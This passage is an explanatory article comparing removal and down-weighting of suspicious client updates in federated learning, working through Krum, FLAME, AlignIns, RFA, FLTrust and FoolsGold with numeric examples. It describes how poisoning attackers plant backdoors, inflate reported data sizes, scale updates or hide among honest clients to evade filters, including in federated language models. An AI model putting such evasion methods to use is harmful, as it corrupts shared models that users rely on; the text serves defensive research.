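# Down-weighting or removing suspicious client updates in federated learning

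## What can a server do with an update it distrusts?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays spread across many devices or organisations. A central server coordinates the participants, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or networked sensors. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the server only the resulting change to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mainly phones in mind, because the words people type are useful for teaching a model to predict the next word but too private to collect in a data centre.

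The server cannot see the private data behind a client's update, so an attacker who controls a few clients can use them to plant hidden behaviour in the shared model. The server can remove a suspicious update from the round, or keep it and give it less weight.

### One round of training

In each round of training, the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model. Each client makes one or more passes over its own data, adjusting the model's parameters after every small batch of examples, and returns the result. The server averages these results to get the model for the next round. In their largest experiment, McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word model on public posts from more than 500,000 authors, with 200 clients in each round. The model took 35 rounds to reach an accuracy that took 820 rounds when each client computed only one step.

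The averaging rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Suppose client k holds nₖ examples and returns the model wₖ, and the clients in the round hold n examples between them. Then

new model = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Because the fractions add up to one, the server can equally well average the changes and add that average to the old model. Write Δₖ for the client update, the difference between wₖ and the old model:

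new model = old model + Σ (nₖ / n) × Δₖ

The weakness in this formula is nₖ, which the server has to take on trust. If ten clients hold equal amounts of data and one of them reports three times as much as it has, its share of the average rises from a tenth to a quarter. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) builds an attack on this weakness. *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of a client lying about its data quantity without tampering with the data itself. With ten clients per round on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell by 2.58% under FedAvg and by between 3.2% and 3.79% under three other training algorithms.

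Many backdoor defences therefore ignore the reported sizes and count every client equally. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) does so for this reason, as does *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences. The drawback is that a client with fifty examples counts as much as one with five thousand. Both the size-weighted and equal-weight versions are called FedAvg, and Dao and colleagues found that papers differ in which they use, so two papers' undefended baselines may differ even without an attack. Here FedAvg means the equal-weight version, in which an attacker gains nothing by misreporting its size.

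### Backdoors and how to measure them

A model with a backdoor answers normally until an input contains a certain trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. The trigger may be a mark that the attacker adds. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) used a red square three pixels wide in the corner of a photograph, with "automobile" as the chosen answer. The trigger may also be something that occurs naturally. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier that labels every purple car a bird, so the attacker does not have to alter the image.

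Nguyen and colleagues formally define the attacker's goal: the poisoned model should give the attacker's answer on every input in the trigger set and the clean model's answer on every other input. The second condition makes a backdoor hard to notice, because a test on clean inputs doesn't trigger it. Malicious clients usually train on a mixture of correctly labelled and triggered examples, so the model learns both tasks.

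An experiment by Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, shows that testing a model on clean images can fail to reveal a backdoor. Four of the 20 clients were malicious, and the task was to sort CIFAR-100 photographs into 100 classes. Under FedAvg, the model classified 53.27% of clean images correctly and, averaged over six attacks, gave the attacker's chosen answer on 99.32% of images containing the trigger. A model trained without the four attackers, whose identities the researchers knew, classified 52.71% of clean images correctly. The poisoned model was, if anything, slightly more accurate on clean images, probably because it also learned from the attackers' unaltered examples.

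Two figures describe the finished model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer, and a defender wants it low. Main-task accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model gets right. ASR depends on when it is measured. Kim and colleagues report it at the last round, whereas Dao and colleagues average it over the last 30 rounds of the attack and also record its peak. In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, the Robust Learning Rate defence had an average ASR of 11.3% and a peak of 100% against a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10.

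The true-positive rate is the share of malicious clients that the server flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest clients that it flags. Nguyen and colleagues, however, use "true-positive rate" for the share of flagged clients that are malicious, which is normally called precision. If a server flags one of four attackers and no honest clients, its true-positive rate is 25% by the usual definition and 100% by theirs.

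### Why honest clients look suspicious

Honest clients seldom hold similar data, which makes false positives more common. A phone, for example, holds one person's messages, which don't resemble the population's. Researchers call such data non-IID, meaning that the clients' examples are not independent draws from one common distribution.

McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case of uneven client data from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so most clients had only two digits. A client with only threes and eights sends an update that improves the model on those digits, while a client with zeros and ones sends an update that changes the model in a different direction. Both clients are honest, but either update may look odd to a server that compares updates with one another.

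Researchers now usually create the differences between clients' data by dividing each class among the clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. A smaller alpha, the distribution's parameter, leaves each class concentrated on fewer clients. Abacha and colleagues and Dao and colleagues use an alpha of 0.5, while Kim and colleagues use 0.1 in their CIFAR-100 experiment, which makes the division much more uneven.

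### One rule for both choices

Give each client update Δᵢ an aggregation weight aᵢ, the factor by which the server multiplies it before averaging. Then

new model = old model + Σ aᵢΔᵢ / Σ aᵢ

Now let the server sort the updates into u trusted ones, each with weight 1, and f flagged ones, each with weight λ (lambda). The rule becomes

new model = old model + (sum of trusted updates + λ × sum of flagged updates) / (u + λf)

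With λ = 1, the flags have no effect, and this is FedAvg. With λ = 0, the flagged updates drop out of the numerator and denominator, leaving the plain average of the trusted updates. This is removal, also called filtering, and Kim and colleagues use this formula. Values between 0 and 1 down-weight the flagged updates. Abacha and colleagues use the general form, with more than one level of λ.

Because the server divides by the sum of the weights, removing an update gives each remaining update a larger share of the step. If the server still divided by the full number of clients, removal would also shorten the step, and a comparison of down-weighting with removal would mix the effect of the weights with the speed of training. Some systems also multiply the weighted average by a constant, the server learning rate, which changes the size of the step but not each update's share of it.

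The rule also fails if every weight is zero, so a defence that removes updates must handle that case. Kim and colleagues set their threshold so that the server always keeps at least the half of the clients with the lowest suspicion scores. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026), the server keeps the old model when fewer than three updates remain in a round it considers suspicious.

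This scale covers both down-weighting and removal, which the literature tends to keep apart. Dao and colleagues, for example, put defences that filter updates before averaging and defences that reduce their influence during averaging in separate families. Some defences fall outside the scale. Some of these take the median of each parameter separately, so that no client has a single weight, and others add noise to the result.

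### The detector and the treatment

A defence of this kind combines a detector, which scores updates or flags some of them, with a treatment, which turns the score or flag into a weight. In principle, any detector can work with any treatment. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), a defence for federated language models, keeps the two separate. Its detector gives each update a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and honest updates typically score below 0.8. A separate function then converts the score into a penalty, such as 0.25 for a score of 0.4 and 0.75 for a score of 0.9. Replacing that function with a cut-off at 0.8 would turn down-weighting into removal without changing the detector.

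Published comparisons usually test one complete defence against another, so the final attack success rate (ASR) reflects both how well the server detects suspicious updates and what it does with them. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, 80 of 200 clients were malicious and had shaped their updates to blend in with honest ones. FLAME's filter alone left the ASR at 100%. The full defence, which also shrinks overly large updates and adds noise, brought the ASR to 0%. Fewer than 6% of the clients the defence flagged were malicious, so a reader who saw only the final ASR would wrongly credit the filter.

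Removing most of the malicious updates does not always stop an attack. Dao and colleagues gave a detector the number of attackers to expect and tested it against an attack whose trigger had been optimised to fool the model. The detector caught 81.8% of the malicious updates and the server removed them, but the attack success rate was still 100%. Part of the reason was outside the server's control, because triggers of this kind fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning began.

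Detection rates can also depend on how a defence treats suspicious updates. FoolsGold lowers clients' weights without classifying any client as malicious, so to calculate its true-positive and false-positive rates, Abacha and colleagues counted a client as detected if its weight fell below 0.5. This counts a client with weight 0.45 the same as one with weight zero, though the first still contributes nearly half an update.

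A fairer test keeps the detector fixed and changes only the treatment. *FLARE* (2025) comes close to this with an ablation (a rerun with one component removed) of "soft exclusion", the step that converts scores into continuous weights. Removing that step caused a drop of 8.38%, compared with 7.61% for removing the multi-dimensional scoring used to compute the weights. On those numbers, the treatment mattered about as much as a central part of the detector.

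### What the server can see, and who attacks it

Removal and down-weighting share a threat model, the assumptions about who attacks and what they can do. The server is honest and sees each client's update separately, but not the data behind it. The attacker fully controls a minority of the clients, including their data, their training procedure and the updates they send. These clients may coordinate.

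The server cannot always see each update separately. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that federated systems may use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals the sum of the updates but hides each one, because an update can leak information about the data that produced it. Under plain secure aggregation, the server cannot flag an individual update or lower its weight. Nguyen and colleagues address this with a version of their defence that runs on encrypted updates through secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together without seeing one another's inputs.

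Dao and colleagues assume the attacker knows nothing about the server's rule, while Nguyen and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker, one who knows the rule fully and shapes updates to suit it. Full knowledge is the safer assumption when judging a defence meant to last.

Many detectors need attackers to be a minority because the server cannot see the clients' data and judges each update by how far it departs from the others. FLAME, for instance, trusts only the cluster that holds more than half of the clients, and it failed in its designers' tests once attackers exceeded half. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) reports that two filtering defences kept the attack success rate near zero as long as clean clients were in the majority, but failed when very many clients each had a few poisoned examples in their data. Each update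 then looked normal, and there was no small group to remove or down-weight.

### A round with twenty clients

To compare down-weighting with removal, suppose twenty clients take part in a round, as in the experiments of Kim and colleagues and of Abacha and colleagues. Four are malicious and sixteen are honest. The detector flags all four malicious clients and also flags five honest ones by mistake.

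That error rate is realistic. Abacha and colleagues tested FLAME's detector on four image datasets under three attacks. It flagged at least 99.8% of the malicious clients and between 31.4% and 32.0% of the honest ones, or about five of sixteen honest clients. The reduced weight in the example, λ = 0.3, also comes from their work. However, their defence applies this weight to a flagged update only after the server has replaced the update's most suspicious layers with those of a trusted client, whereas in the example the server uses the flagged update unaltered.

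| Group | Clients | Weight under FedAvg | Weight under removal | Weight under down-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, not flagged | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest, flagged by mistake | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Malicious, flagged | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

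## How does a server remove suspicious updates?

The hard part of removal is deciding which updates to flag. In the twenty-client round above, the server must do this using only the twenty updates, each a long list of numbers.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Much of the work on filtering starts from Krum, a rule that Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues introduced in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017); the conference version is *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). They designed it for a group of computers training one model together, some of which might be "Byzantine", meaning they can do anything, including collude.

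A server can pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This withstands one attacker but not two. One attacker sends an update so extreme that the average of all the updates ends up far from the honest ones, and the other sends that average. The average of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server picks the second attacker's update.

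Krum avoids the trap by ignoring distant updates. Suppose there are n clients and the server expects at most f attackers. For each update i, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances:

score(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates j closest to i

The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With twenty clients and f = 4, each score covers 14 neighbours.

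The score covers only n − f − 2 neighbours because an honest client has n − f − 1 honest companions. At least one honest update therefore always falls outside its neighbourhood, and any malicious update inside the neighbourhood is no farther away than that honest one. Blanchard and colleagues use this to limit how far the winning update can be from the true gradient (the change that would best reduce the error over all the data), even when the winner is malicious. The argument needs 2f + 2 < n, which allows one attacker among five clients and eight among twenty.

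It also requires honest updates to be similar. The proof assumes that honest participants draw their data from the same distribution and that their updates typically differ from the true gradient by only a small fraction of its length, about a tenth for twenty clients and four attackers. Clients with non-IID data will often violate both assumptions.

### Five updates, worked through

Suppose a model has two parameters and a round has five clients, with f = 1, so each score covers two neighbours. Honest clients A, B, C and D send (4, 4), (5, 4), (4, 6) and (6, 5). The attacker, X, sends (−20, −20). The plain average is (−0.2, −0.2), so under FedAvg one client has moved the model in the opposite direction to all four honest updates.

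| Update | Squared distances to its two nearest neighbours | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| A (4, 4) | 1 and 4 | 5 |
| B (5, 4) | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| C (4, 6) | 4 and 5 | 9 |
| D (6, 5) | 2 and 5 | 7 |
| X (−20, −20) | 1152 and 1201 | 2353 |

Krum applies only B's update, so it discards three honest updates along with X. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 4, it removes only X and returns (4.75, 4.75), the average of the honest updates.

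If X sends (5, 5) instead, the scores become 3 for A, 2 for B, 6 for C, 3 for D and 2 for X. Multi-Krum with m = 4 now keeps the attacker and removes C, an honest client whose data produced a slightly different update. An update at (5, 5) can do little harm to a model with two parameters, but a real model has millions, so an update close to the others can still contain a backdoor. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers* (2026) also notes that Multi-Krum misses malicious updates near their neighbours because it scores updates one at a time.

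### Guessing the number of attackers

Krum and Multi-Krum both need a value for f, and Multi-Krum also needs m. The Multi-Krum code in Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, takes both as inputs, according to *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*.

A common choice is to keep m = n − f updates, where n is the number of clients in the round and f is the estimated number of attackers. If a server in a twenty-client round guesses two attackers when there are four, it keeps eighteen updates, at least two of them malicious. If it guesses eight, it keeps twelve and discards updates from at least four honest clients. The number of attackers also changes from round to round. Dao and colleagues simulate 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and pick ten at random for each round, so about one round in three has no attacker. In the test described earlier, they told Multi-Krum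 how many attackers to expect, which a real server would not know. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses Krum when the server relies on an estimate that may be wrong.

Two procedures have nearly the same name. Blanchard and colleagues analysed m-Krum, in which the server picks one update by Krum, removes it from the pool, rescores the rest and repeats until it has m updates to average. Their guarantee holds only while n − m > 2f + 2, so with twenty clients and four attackers the server can average at most nine updates. Flower's code and the 2026 paper use a simpler version, which scores every update once and keeps the m lowest-scoring ones. Blanchard and colleagues mentioned this shortcut in 2017 but left its proof open.

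### Keeping the majority cluster

FLAME, which Nguyen and colleagues released in 2021 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, does not require the number of attackers as an input. The team designed it in response to filters that sort updates into two groups and always discard the smaller one. Such a filter removes honest clients even when nobody is attacking. An attacker can also exploit it by having a few clients send decoys, which are random updates so strange that they form the small group by themselves. The backdoored updates then land in the large group with the honest ones.

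FLAME begins with the angle between each pair of updates, which it measures by cosine distance: 0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions. Length plays no part. The updates (5, 4) and (50, 40) have a cosine distance of 0, so an attacker cannot change its place in the clustering by scaling its update up. (Strictly, this is true of the changes that clients make. The printed algorithm compares the clients' whole models, and scaling a change does alter the direction of the whole model.)

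In FLAME, the server runs HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that links the closest points first and doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance. The minimum cluster size is n/2 + 1, where n is the number of clients (eleven if there are twenty), so there can be only one cluster. The server removes every update outside it, however many different backdoors or decoys those updates contain.

Next, the server clips the remaining updates, shrinking any that are longer than the median to the median length. It calculates the median from all the updates, including those it has just removed. If the median is 6.4, an update of (50, 40) shrinks to (5, 4). Including the removed updates keeps the median within the range of honest lengths as long as most clients are honest, even if the filter has removed honest clients by mistake. The server then averages the clipped set and adds Gaussian noise in proportion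 to the median length. The factor is 0.001 for image and text models, and 0.01 for a model that detects intrusions in network traffic.

### Why FLAME lets some malicious updates through

FLAME's filter is meant to remove only malicious updates that have a large effect. Nguyen and colleagues argue that no filter can catch every malicious update, because the attacker controls how far its updates differ from the honest ones. A stricter filter would also reject more honest clients. But an attacker whose updates stay close to the honest ones loses much of the attack's effect, and FLAME relies on clipping and noise to counter the rest.

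They tested noise alone and in combination with clustering and clipping on the intrusion-detection data, with 40 malicious clients among 100. Noise alone had to be strong to bring the attack success rate (ASR) to zero, and main-task accuracy fell to 54.2%. After clustering, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy was 80.5%. Adding clipping at the same noise level kept the ASR at zero and raised accuracy to 100%.

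The case for adding noise rests more on experiments like this one than on theory. Nguyen and colleagues derive the noise level from differential privacy, which limits how far one training example can change the probability of any result. The limit allows probabilities to differ by a factor of up to e to the power ε, so a useful guarantee needs a small ε. FLAME's values of ε range from 395 to 4,191, which are so large that the limit rules out practically nothing.

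The paper defines two of its filter metrics unusually. Its "true-positive rate" is the share of removed updates that are malicious. The text describes its "true-negative rate" as the share of honest models that the filter accepts, but the formula gives the share of accepted models that are honest. Only the formula fits the results, since the rate on Reddit is 100% although most of the removed updates were honest. The table below relabels both columns. The attack, constrain-and-scale, trains the malicious model to stay close to honest ones and then adjusts the size of its update.

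| Dataset | Removed updates that were malicious | Kept updates that were honest | ASR, no defence | ASR, full FLAME | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, full FLAME under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit (next word) | 22.2% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 23.8% | 86.2% | 81.9% | 0% | 92.2% | 91.9% |
| IoT-Traffic (intrusions) | 59.5% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% |

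On Reddit and IoT-Traffic, FLAME's filter removed every malicious update but also removed honest ones. Krum's results in the same comparison suggest roughly how many clients took part. Krum keeps one update, which on Reddit was malicious, and 9.1% of the updates it removed were also malicious. That fits a round of 100 clients with ten attackers. Of the updates FLAME removed on Reddit, 22.2% were malicious, which would then mean that it removed all ten attackers' updates and 35 of the 90 honest ones. On CIFAR-10, nearly one in seven of the updates FLAME kept was malicious, but the ASR was still zero. FLAME's clipping and noise are meant to neutralize malicious updates that the filter misses.

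The filter does much worse against an attacker who knows how it works. In the 200-client test described earlier, each malicious client used a different share of poisoned data, between 5% and 20%. The malicious updates filled the gap between the honest updates and the clear outliers, so the clustering grouped them all together. Only a third of the updates the filter kept were honest, and the filter alone left the ASR at 100%. In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, FLAME's filter also caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates in a simple fixed-trigger attack.

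For this reason, testing the clustering alone does not test FLAME as a whole. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a paper on backdoors in federated graph neural networks reported bypassing FLAME, but the researchers had implemented only the clustering. They corrected the claim after talking with Nguyen's group.

### Direction and signs

AlignIns, a more recent filter, compares each update with a shared reference in two ways, instead of comparing updates with one another. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), who describe it in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, argue that honest clients with non-IID data differ so much that the angles between pairs of updates become unreliable.

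One signal is the cosine of the angle between a client's update and the current global model. Malicious clients reportedly tend to have similar values that differ from those of honest clients. The other signal is based on whether a client raises or lowers each parameter. The server takes a vote on whether each parameter should go up or down, then checks only the 30% of parameters that a given client changed most. The client's score is the share of these changes that match the vote. For example, if the server checks three parameters that were all voted up, and the client raised two and lowered one, the client scores two thirds. Checking only the largest changes keeps the many unimportant parameters from dominating the score.

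The server removes any client that lies more than one standard deviation from the median on either signal. It doesn't need to guess the number of attackers. Clients that agree too closely with the majority also stand out. When Xu and colleagues had attackers copy the majority's signs exactly, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was only 1.82%. But the limit is strict. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the clients will fall outside it on each signal, even when no one is attacking.

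The server then clips the remaining updates to their median length. Xu and colleagues compute this median after filtering because they expect honest updates to be more likely to determine it then. FLAME instead computes the median over all updates, in case the filter has removed honest clients.

Their ablation used twenty clients, four of them malicious, on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. The attack success rate was 94.07% with the sign signal alone, 77.58% with the direction signal alone, and 47.04% with both. Adding the last step, clipping, reduced it to 1.70%. So although its designers class the defence as filtering, much of its success here came from clipping, which shrinks updates without removing them. When the data were IID, either signal was enough by itself.

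Setting the limits too loose or too tight can weaken the defense. Doubling both limits to two standard deviations raised the ASR from 1.70% to 57.47%. Against an attack that keeps malicious models within a set distance of the global model, halving only the limit on the direction signal raised the ASR from 2.31% to 63.60%, perhaps because the stricter test removed honest updates and left malicious ones in place.

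### What the AlignIns analysis assumes

Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the squared distance between the filter's output and the average of all the honest updates. The proof assumes that fewer than a third of the clients are malicious, that the randomness in honest training is bounded, and that the honest clients' data differ by no more than a fixed amount. The limits on the two signals must also be loose enough for the filter to keep at least n − 2m updates, where m is now the number of attackers. For twenty clients and four attackers, that is twelve. If c is the clipping length, the bound is

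(1 + m/(n − 2m)) × ((2/ε + 1)(2ν + ζ) + 8c²)

where ν measures the randomness in honest training, ζ the differences between honest clients, and ε how far the attackers are below a third (here it has nothing to do with privacy).

The proof of AlignIns's error bound does not use the direction signal or the sign signal. It requires only that the server keep enough updates and clip them, so the bound would also hold for a server that kept twelve clients at random and clipped their updates. The evidence that AlignIns finds attackers is therefore entirely experimental. The bound is also weak in size. With twenty clients and four attackers, its last term alone is about 10.7c², where c is the clipping threshold. If the honest average has length at most c, clipping alone keeps the squared distance between it and the server's average to at most 4c², with no detector.

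Xu and colleagues compare their bound for AlignIns with a bound from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) for a slight variant of Krum. Both depend on the number of attackers in the same way. The Krum bound is a multiple of the spread among the honest updates. For twenty clients and four attackers, it is eight times the spread. It falls to zero as the honest updates become identical, whereas the 8c² term in the AlignIns bound stays above zero as long as the updates have nonzero length.

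### The case for removal

The best argument for giving suspicious updates zero weight is a short proof by Blanchard and colleagues. If the server combines updates using fixed nonzero weights, an attacker who knows the other updates can choose its own so that the weighted sum equals any result it likes. A small weight only means that the attacker has to send a larger update.

In the twenty-client round, each down-weighted update has a weight of λ = 0.3, and all the weights add up to 13.7. A flagged attacker that multiplies its update by 3.3 regains the influence of an unflagged client, and one that multiplies it by 46 moves the model by the full length of its original update. Removal gives the update a weight of zero, so multiplying it has no effect. Xu and colleagues similarly call methods that reduce influence inherently limited, because some of the malicious contribution always remains.

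Clipping considerably weakens the argument for removing suspicious updates instead of down-weighting them. If the server limits every update to a maximum length and then gives flagged updates a weight of 0.3, a flagged attacker can contribute at most 0.3 of that length. The remaining reason for removal is that this smaller amount still gets through in every round the attacker joins.

Removal also leaves a clearer record than down-weighting. The server can store a list of the clients it included in each round, and an auditor with the stored updates can check the average against that list. For this check, FLAME's server would also have to record the noise it added. An excluded client can ask for the reason. If a backdoor turns up later, investigators can rule out any client that the server excluded in every round, whereas under down-weighting every client with a fractional weight remains a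 possible contributor. These benefits depend on knowing who sent each update, and Xu and colleagues assume that clients send their updates anonymously.

A removed update can still affect the round indirectly. In FLAME it counts towards the median that sets the clipping length, so it can change how far the server shrinks the remaining updates. In AlignIns it counts towards the majority vote on the signs, which can change which other updates the server keeps.

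The server removes only the updates its detector flags, and a mistake can help the attacker more than having no defence. When Multi-Krum kept the attacker's update at (5, 5) and removed client C's, the attacker's share of the average rose from a fifth to a quarter. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same effect at full scale on CIFAR-10, where the constrain-and-scale attack had a success rate of 81.9% against an undefended server and 100% against Krum.

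## How does a server reduce their weight instead?

A server that down-weights updates gives each one an aggregation weight, without having to classify the client as honest or malicious. Some rules base the weight on the update's length or its distance from the other updates. Others compare its direction with that of an update the server trusts, or with the directions of the other clients' updates. Honest clients can score poorly on any of these measures, and which ones do depends on the measure.

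### Clipping is a weight

After filtering, FLAME and AlignIns both shrink updates that exceed a length bound. This step, norm clipping, looks like something separate from weighting, but shrinking an update just means multiplying it by a number. If the bound is S, the weight is

aᵢ = min(1, S / ‖Δᵢ‖)

where ‖Δᵢ‖ is the length of the update. In the Krum example, honest clients A, B, C and D sent (4, 4), (5, 4), (4, 6) and (6, 5), and the attacker X sent (−20, −20). The median length is 7.21, which belongs to C. If the server clips to it, A, B and C keep a weight of 1, D gets 0.92 and X gets 0.25.

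X's weight is close to the 0.3 of the twenty-client round, although no detector has flagged any client. The general rule divides by the sum of the weights, but after clipping the server normally divides by the number of clients, so clipping also shortens the step. Here the result is (2.69, 2.70), compared with (−0.2, −0.2) for the plain average and (4.75, 4.75) for the honest clients alone.

The weight depends only on the update's length. X gains nothing by doubling its update, because its weight then halves. But an honest client also loses weight if its update is long, perhaps because it trained for more steps or holds unusual data, while a backdoored update shorter than the bound keeps its full weight.

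### Distance from the middle

Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, replace the average with the geometric median, in a method they call RFA. The average minimises the total squared distance to the updates. The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance, without the squares:

minimise Σ nₖ × ‖z − Δₖ‖

Squaring the distance makes an update pull harder the farther away it is, whereas without the square its pull is proportional to its size nₖ at any distance.

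No simple formula gives the geometric median, so the server approaches it by repeated weighted averaging, known as the smoothed Weiszfeld algorithm. From a current guess z, each repetition computes

βₖ = nₖ / max(ν, ‖z − Δₖ‖)

new z = Σ βₖΔₖ / Σ βₖ

The constant ν, set to 0.000001, prevents division by zero when the guess equals a client's update. Pillutla and colleagues apply the formula to the clients' models instead of their updates, but the weights are the same because subtracting the old model from all of them leaves the distances unchanged. They found that three repetitions are usually enough.

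The next table applies the rule to the same five updates, with equal sizes and the plain average as the first guess.

| Update | Share under FedAvg | Share in repetition 1 | Share in repetition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (4, 4) | 20% | 27.6% | 65.8% |
| B (5, 4) | 20% | 24.5% | 18.3% |
| C (4, 6) | 20% | 21.9% | 8.0% |
| D (6, 5) | 20% | 20.2% | 7.5% |
| X (−20, −20) | 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Result | (−0.2, −0.2) | (3.25, 3.24) | (4.23, 4.13) |

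X has almost no influence left, but C and D have also lost more than half of theirs, only because A and B are closer to the median. Honest updates to a large model probably differ less in their distance from the median, so the effect should be milder in practice, but it still falls on clients with unusual data.

An attacker who stays near the middle benefits from the same rule. If X sends (5, 5), as in the second Krum example, it gets 49% of the weight in the first repetition because it lies closest to the plain average. A client can also raise its weight by exaggerating its reported size, nₖ. The experiments in *FedSECA* (2024) use a version of RFA that gives all clients equal starting weights.

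RFA can also work under secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. The server sends out its current guess, each client measures its update's distance from that guess and computes βₖ, and the cryptographic protocol reveals only the weighted average. This takes three times the communication of an ordinary round. It also assumes that malicious clients report their distances truthfully after sending poisoned updates. Pillutla and colleagues acknowledge that no rule of this kind works if clients also lie during aggregation. Against an attacker who fully controls its clients, the server therefore has to see the updates and measure the distances itself, which gives up the privacy of secure aggregation.

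### Agreement with the server's own data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) argue in *FLTrust* that earlier defences are weak because the server has no update it knows to be honest. Their server produces one by collecting a small clean set of examples, the root dataset, and training the current model on it in every round, as a client would. About 100 examples can be enough. The researchers note that Google had its own employees type on its phone keyboard to produce this sort of data.

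Let Δ₀ be the server's own update and cᵢ the cosine of the angle between Δ₀ and client i's update. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The client's trust score is

TSᵢ = max(0, cᵢ)

The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and takes the weighted average:

global update = Σ TSᵢ × (‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δᵢ‖) × Δᵢ / Σ TSᵢ

Unlike clipping, the rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues reason that short updates more often come from honest clients, so lengthening them reduces the attackers' influence. They leave the server's own update out of the average because its trust score would be 1, which could let it outweigh honest clients who have much more data.

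Suppose the server's update is (3, 4), which has length 5, and four honest clients and one malicious client, M, take part.

| Client | Update sent | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (honest) | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| F (honest) | (0, 10) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0, 5) |
| G (honest) | (5, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | (5, 0) |
| H (honest) | (3, −4) | −0.28 | 0 | (3, −4) |
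| M (malicious) | (48, 14) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (4.8, 1.4) |

The global update is (3.38, 2.53), whereas FedAvg would give (12, 4.6). Rescaling has kept M from dominating through the length of its update. But M's trust score is higher than G's, and because H has dropped out, M holds 25% of the total weight, more than the 20% it would have if all five clients counted equally.

This rule penalises honest clients like H. H trains on examples of something the root dataset lacks, such as a particular digit or dialect, so its update points away from the server's. M gets a good score because the correctly labelled examples in its training mixture make much of its update agree with the server's.

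Because the reference doesn't come from the clients, FLTrust doesn't need most of them to be honest, and Cao and colleagues report that it kept its accuracy with up to 60% of clients malicious. A clean reference is less useful against a well-made backdoor. Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested defences of this type on network-intrusion data in *When Does Trust Help?*. FLTrust reduced the attack success rate for weak triggers but gave no protection against a strong one on two of the three datasets.

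### Resemblance to other clients

FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates look too much alike, whereas Krum and FLAME treat an update as suspicious when it lies far from the others. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) designed FoolsGold in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* to counter an attacker who joins under many false identities, called sybils. The sybils share one goal, so their updates should point in similar directions, while honest clients' updates should differ because their data differ. In the paper's test with ten honest clients and no defence, two sybils made the model read 96.2% of handwritten 1s as 7s.

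The server first adds up everything that each client has sent so far:

Hᵢ = sum of client i's updates over all rounds

The server then computes the cosine similarity simᵢⱼ between every pair of these sums and records each client's highest value, vᵢ = maxⱼ simᵢⱼ. It compares sums because training on small random batches makes single updates noisy, so two sybils may look different in any one round. For large networks, the server compares only the output layer, where the size of a parameter shows how much it affects the prediction. It can also focus on the most influential of these parameters, so that sybils can't disguise themselves by changing irrelevant ones.

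An honest client may resemble a sybil by accident. Fung and colleagues add a step called pardoning for this case. If client j's highest similarity is greater than client i's, the server lowers the similarity on i's side only:

if vⱼ > vᵢ, then simᵢⱼ becomes simᵢⱼ × vᵢ / vⱼ

Next it turns similarity into a preliminary weight and divides by the largest, so that at least one client has full weight:

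rᵢ = (1 − maxⱼ simᵢⱼ) / (largest such value among all clients)

The last step passes rᵢ through a logit function, which spreads out the values near 0 and 1:

aᵢ = κ × (ln(rᵢ / (1 − rᵢ)) + 0.5)

The server sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1, and adds Σ aᵢΔᵢ to the model. κ is a confidence setting, which Fung and colleagues left at 1 in their tests. They needed the logit because sybils' updates are rarely identical, so each sybil would otherwise keep a small weight. In their largest attack, with 990 sybils, a leftover weight of 0.08 each would add up to the influence of about 79 clients at full weight.

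The table works through three honest clients, P, Q and R, and two sybils, Y and Z, for a model with three parameters.

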